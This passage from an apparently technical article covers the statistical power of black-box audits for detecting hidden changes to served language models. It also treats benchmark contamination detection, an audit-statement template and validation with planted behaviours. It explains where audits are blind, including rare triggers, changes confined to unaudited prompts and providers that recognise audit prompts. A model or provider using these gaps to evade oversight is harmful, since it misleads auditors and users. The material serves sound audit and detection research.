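In 1968, Lloyd Currie of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) worked out the same idea for measurements of radioactivity. According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, Currie applied eight common definitions of "detection limit" to one measurement and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. So he defined three limits. The critical level is the reading above which the analyst reports a signal, and the detection limit is the true signal that produces such a reading 95% of the time. The determination limit is the smallest true signal that the analyst can measure to a stated precision. For noise with a standard deviation of σ and a precision of 10%, the three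 limits are 1.64σ, 3.29σ and 10σ.

In the audit of 10,000 samples, σ is 0.005. The auditor reports a change if more than 50.8% of the answers are "yes", but can reliably detect only a rise to 51.6% or more. If the true probability of a "yes" is 50.8%, the test misses the change half the time. Changes smaller than the 51.6% minimum can still be detected, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out for comparisons of accuracy. This test would detect a change with half the minimum's divergence 75% of the time.

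The probability that a model is unchanged after a clean result depends on how likely a modification was beforehand, so a clean result does not by itself make that probability 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) weighs a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which here is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. An auditor who gave a change of the minimum size a 50% probability before the test should lower it to 5% after a clean result, and one who started at 90% should lower it to 32%.

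After collecting the data, the auditor can also calculate how large a change the data are consistent with. Suppose 5,030 of the 10,000 answers are "yes". The 90% confidence interval for the probability runs from 0.495 to 0.511. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that in an equivalence test, the researcher chooses in advance a margin within which differences don't matter, and concludes that two things are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside it. This audit would pass with a margin of 0.015 and fail with one of 0.010. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin the data support, which here is 0.011.

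### How each unknown weakens the claim

The figure of 0.00054 nats applies only if the auditor knows the direction of the change and the exact reference distribution, and nothing harmless varies. The table shows how the figure changes when one of these conditions fails, still with 10,000 samples from the served model and error rates of 5%.

| Situation | Minimum detectable change (nats per sample) |
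|---|---|
| Known direction, known reference | 0.00054 |
| Tolerance for a harmless shift of 0.003 | 0.00076 |
| Reference known only from 10,000 earlier samples | 0.0011 |
| Unknown direction in 1,000 dimensions | 0.0079 |
| Change confined to 1% of the audited prompts | 0.054 on those prompts |
| Change confined to prompts outside the audit | No limit |

With a tolerance of 0.003, the smallest rise the auditor can promise to catch is one to 0.5195 instead of 0.5165. If the reference also comes from samples, its noise raises Currie's detection limit from 3.29σ to 4.65σ, which doubles the smallest detectable divergence. In 1,000 dimensions, the dimension penalty makes the smallest detectable divergence about 15 times larger.

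The last two rows follow from averaging over prompts. By the prompt-share bound, an average of 0.00054 nats allows up to 0.054 nats on prompts that make up 1% of the audit, enough to raise the probability of "yes" on them from 0.50 to 0.66. If the direction is also unknown, the minimum detectable change on those prompts rises to 0.79 nats. The auditor then couldn't promise to catch even a 50:50 answer becoming completely certain, which produces only 0.69 nats.

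### Benchmark contamination as a worked example

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions appeared in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ask what it means when a detector finds no contamination, since the benchmark may be clean or the detector may have too little power.

They describe the benchmark as a mixture. Take some measurement, such as how well the model predicts the text of a question. Let P₀ be its distribution for questions the model has not seen, and P₁ its distribution for questions it has. If the model has seen a share ε of the benchmark, the measurement for a random question has the distribution

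Q_ε = (1 − ε)P₀ + εP₁.

The same formula describes a provider that sends a random share ε of requests to a modified model. As in that case, the Fisher information about ε at ε = 0 is the chi-squared divergence χ²(P₁ ‖ P₀). The score there is P₁(y)/P₀(y) − 1, which averages zero under P₀, and its mean square is

F(0) = Σ [P₁(y) − P₀(y)]² / P₀(y).

For other shares, Q_ε replaces P₀ in the denominator, and at ε = 1 the Fisher information is χ²(P₀ ‖ P₁).

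The likelihood ratio for one question is 1 + ε(P₁/P₀ − 1), and its mean square under P₀ is 1 + ε²χ². For m independent questions the mean squares multiply. Since total variation distance is at most half the square root of the chi-squared divergence, every detector satisfies

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√[(1 + ε²χ²)ᵐ − 1].

Detection therefore requires ε√(mχ²) to be of order 1 or more. If training on a question does not affect the measurement, χ² is zero and no number of questions is enough. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins argument tightens this limit by replacing the factor of ½ with √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.22.

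In practice nobody knows P₁/P₀, so detectors average some simpler score. Shihab and colleagues define a detector's efficacy e as the gap between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation on unseen ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e is never more than √χ². With 5% false alarms and 80% power, the smallest detectable share is about

2.49/(e√m).

With 1,000 questions, this share is 8% for an efficacy of 1 and 31% for an efficacy of 0.25. With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.1, it exceeds 100%, so the detector would often miss a benchmark that the model had seen in full. The formula covers only detectors that average their scores. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) analyses higher criticism, a method that combines many p-values and can be used without knowing the share or the strength of the signal.

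The researchers measured efficacy on questions whose status they knew, then used it to predict power on others. In six combinations of model and text, the predictions accounted for 83% to 98% of the variation in power. But the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier could separate them with an AUC of about 0.95 without using the model, so the detectors may have been responding to subject matter.

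For a fairer test, Shihab and colleagues split single collections at random into two sets of 700 texts and trained models further on one set. Nine of the 12 combinations passed their check for differences in content. For detecting a seen share of 20% with 80% power, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts. The actual power at those sizes was 1% to 74%, so the formula failed in all nine.

Shihab and colleagues have not isolated the cause, but it is probably in part that a 20% share is not a small change. If seen texts score three standard deviations higher than unseen ones and vary just as much, the mixture has 2.4 times the variance of unseen texts alone. Allowing for this lowers the predicted power from 80% to about 70%. The samples were also small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

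Simulation worked better than the formula. The researchers repeatedly resampled the calibration scores, ran the actual test on them and increased the sample size until the power was high enough. In eight of the nine combinations, this method recommended 30 to 120 texts, and the measured power was 79% to 92%. In the ninth, where the formula's power had been 1%, it returned no recommended size.

The kind of exposure mattered too. In another experiment, they added test questions to a small model's training data and compared it with a copy trained without them. Exact copies widened the gap between seen and unseen questions by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. The ranking is only suggestive because the amounts of added text differed. Still, a clean result from this detector provides no evidence about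 exposure to answers alone.

### A template for an audit statement

An auditor of a remote model can report the same kind of information. The table gives a template, filled in for an imaginary audit of an open-weight model that the provider might have rounded to 4 bits.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference | Released 16-bit weights, identified by their digest, with no system prompt |
| Access | Black-box, temperature 1, from March 1 to 7 |
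| Audit distribution | 10,000 different prompts: 90% ordinary requests and 10% harmful ones, one response each |
| Test | Log-likelihood ratio between a 4-bit copy and the original |
| Error rates | 5% false alarms; 5% misses at the minimum detectable change |
| Minimum detectable change | 0.00054 nats per sample in the direction of 4-bit rounding |
| Result | No change detected, with the estimated size of the change and its 90% interval |
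| Outside its reach | Changes unlike 4-bit rounding; rare triggers; long sessions; changes after March 7; a provider that recognises the audit |

Most readers won't know what a nat is, so the auditor should translate the minimum into familiar terms. For example, if the modified model answers "yes" 60% of the time instead of 50%, a minimum of 0.00054 nats corresponds to sending 16% of requests to the modified model.

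Kaur proposes a longer template for tests of harmful behaviour, with 22 items for each category of harm. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, she found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of whole companies, also lists what an audit can detect, such as negligence and selective reporting of favourable results. Publishing the individual prompts and responses would let others repeat the analysis, but a provider could then recognise those prompts in a later audit.

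### Validating the claim with planted changes

The minimum detectable change given in the statement is a prediction, and the contamination study shows how wrong such predictions can be. The auditor can check the prediction by planting changes in copies of the reference model, as described earlier.

The changes should cover a range of sizes. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned models for between 1 and 4,096 steps, and removed between about one weight in a million and all of them. An auditor can also create a range by scaling a single change. Applying half of a weight change cuts its divergence to about a quarter, and sending only a tenth of requests to the modified copy cuts it to about a hundredth. An auditor with access to the weights can compute each copy's actual divergence on the audit distribution and plot the test's power against it. The minimum detectable change is the smallest divergence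 above which power stays over 95%.

The number of trials limits what the auditor can conclude. To show with 95% confidence that the test's power is at least 95%, the auditor needs it to catch a planted change in 59 trials out of 59. The auditor also needs trials with no change, to measure the false-alarm rate. Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, which is enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Modified and unmodified copies should run on the same hardware and software, or the test may be detecting differences in hardware or software instead of the change to the model.

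Trials are less informative if the investigator knows that every model has been altered. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with implanted behaviours, and one of its prompts for the investigating AI states that a behaviour has been implanted. Trials with this prompt measure how often the AI identifies the behaviour, but not how often it would accuse an unmodified model. Kaur shows why both rates matter. If a red-team exercise produces harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean exercise provides 3.2 bits of evidence of safety. If the rate for safe models is instead 85%, five clean exercises together provide only 2.9 bits.

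Testing an audit with planted changes validates it only for similar changes. An auditor who has planted rounding and fine-tuning has not measured the audit's power to detect a new system prompt.

### Common errors

People often mistake a high p-value for proof that nothing changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Of the 1,398 that involved older, community-made versions, 26.5% showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, 4.9% showed that accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's, and 69.2% showed neither. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance.

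A report of "no significant difference" that gives no minimum detectable change or margin is the sign of this error. An equivalence test avoids the error but needs enough data. Singh calculates that a typical comparison on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, needs 2,164 questions to establish equivalence within two points with 80% power. That is too few, because when the true difference is zero, the estimate can be either too high or too low to establish equivalence. With 2,164 questions the power is only 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000.

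Another error is to count repeated responses to one prompt as if they came from different prompts. Suppose a modification affects 1% of prompts. An audit of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including no affected prompts, even if it collects 100 responses to each. An audit of 10,000 different prompts will almost certainly include some. Repeated responses are fine if the auditor's claim covers only the prompts tested, as with border inputs.

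A report that gives the number of responses but not the number of distinct prompts may have wrongly treated responses to the same prompt as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that this error would have inflated the effective sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold. The usual correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of responses per prompt and r is the correlation between them. With 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and the minimum detectable change rises from 0.00054 to 0.0059 nats. Software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for the correlation by resampling whole groups of responses. This works poorly with few prompts, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

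Auditors also go wrong by reporting a single average KL divergence for the whole audit, with no breakdown by type of prompt, when the harm is concentrated in rare prompts. An average of 0.00054 nats could consist of 5.4 nats on one prompt in 10,000, which is enough for the changed model to always give a response that the reference model gives less than 1% of the time. Counts of harmful responses can also miss rare harms. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Reporting the number of prompts and the minimum detectable change for each type of request would show readers where the audit has little power.
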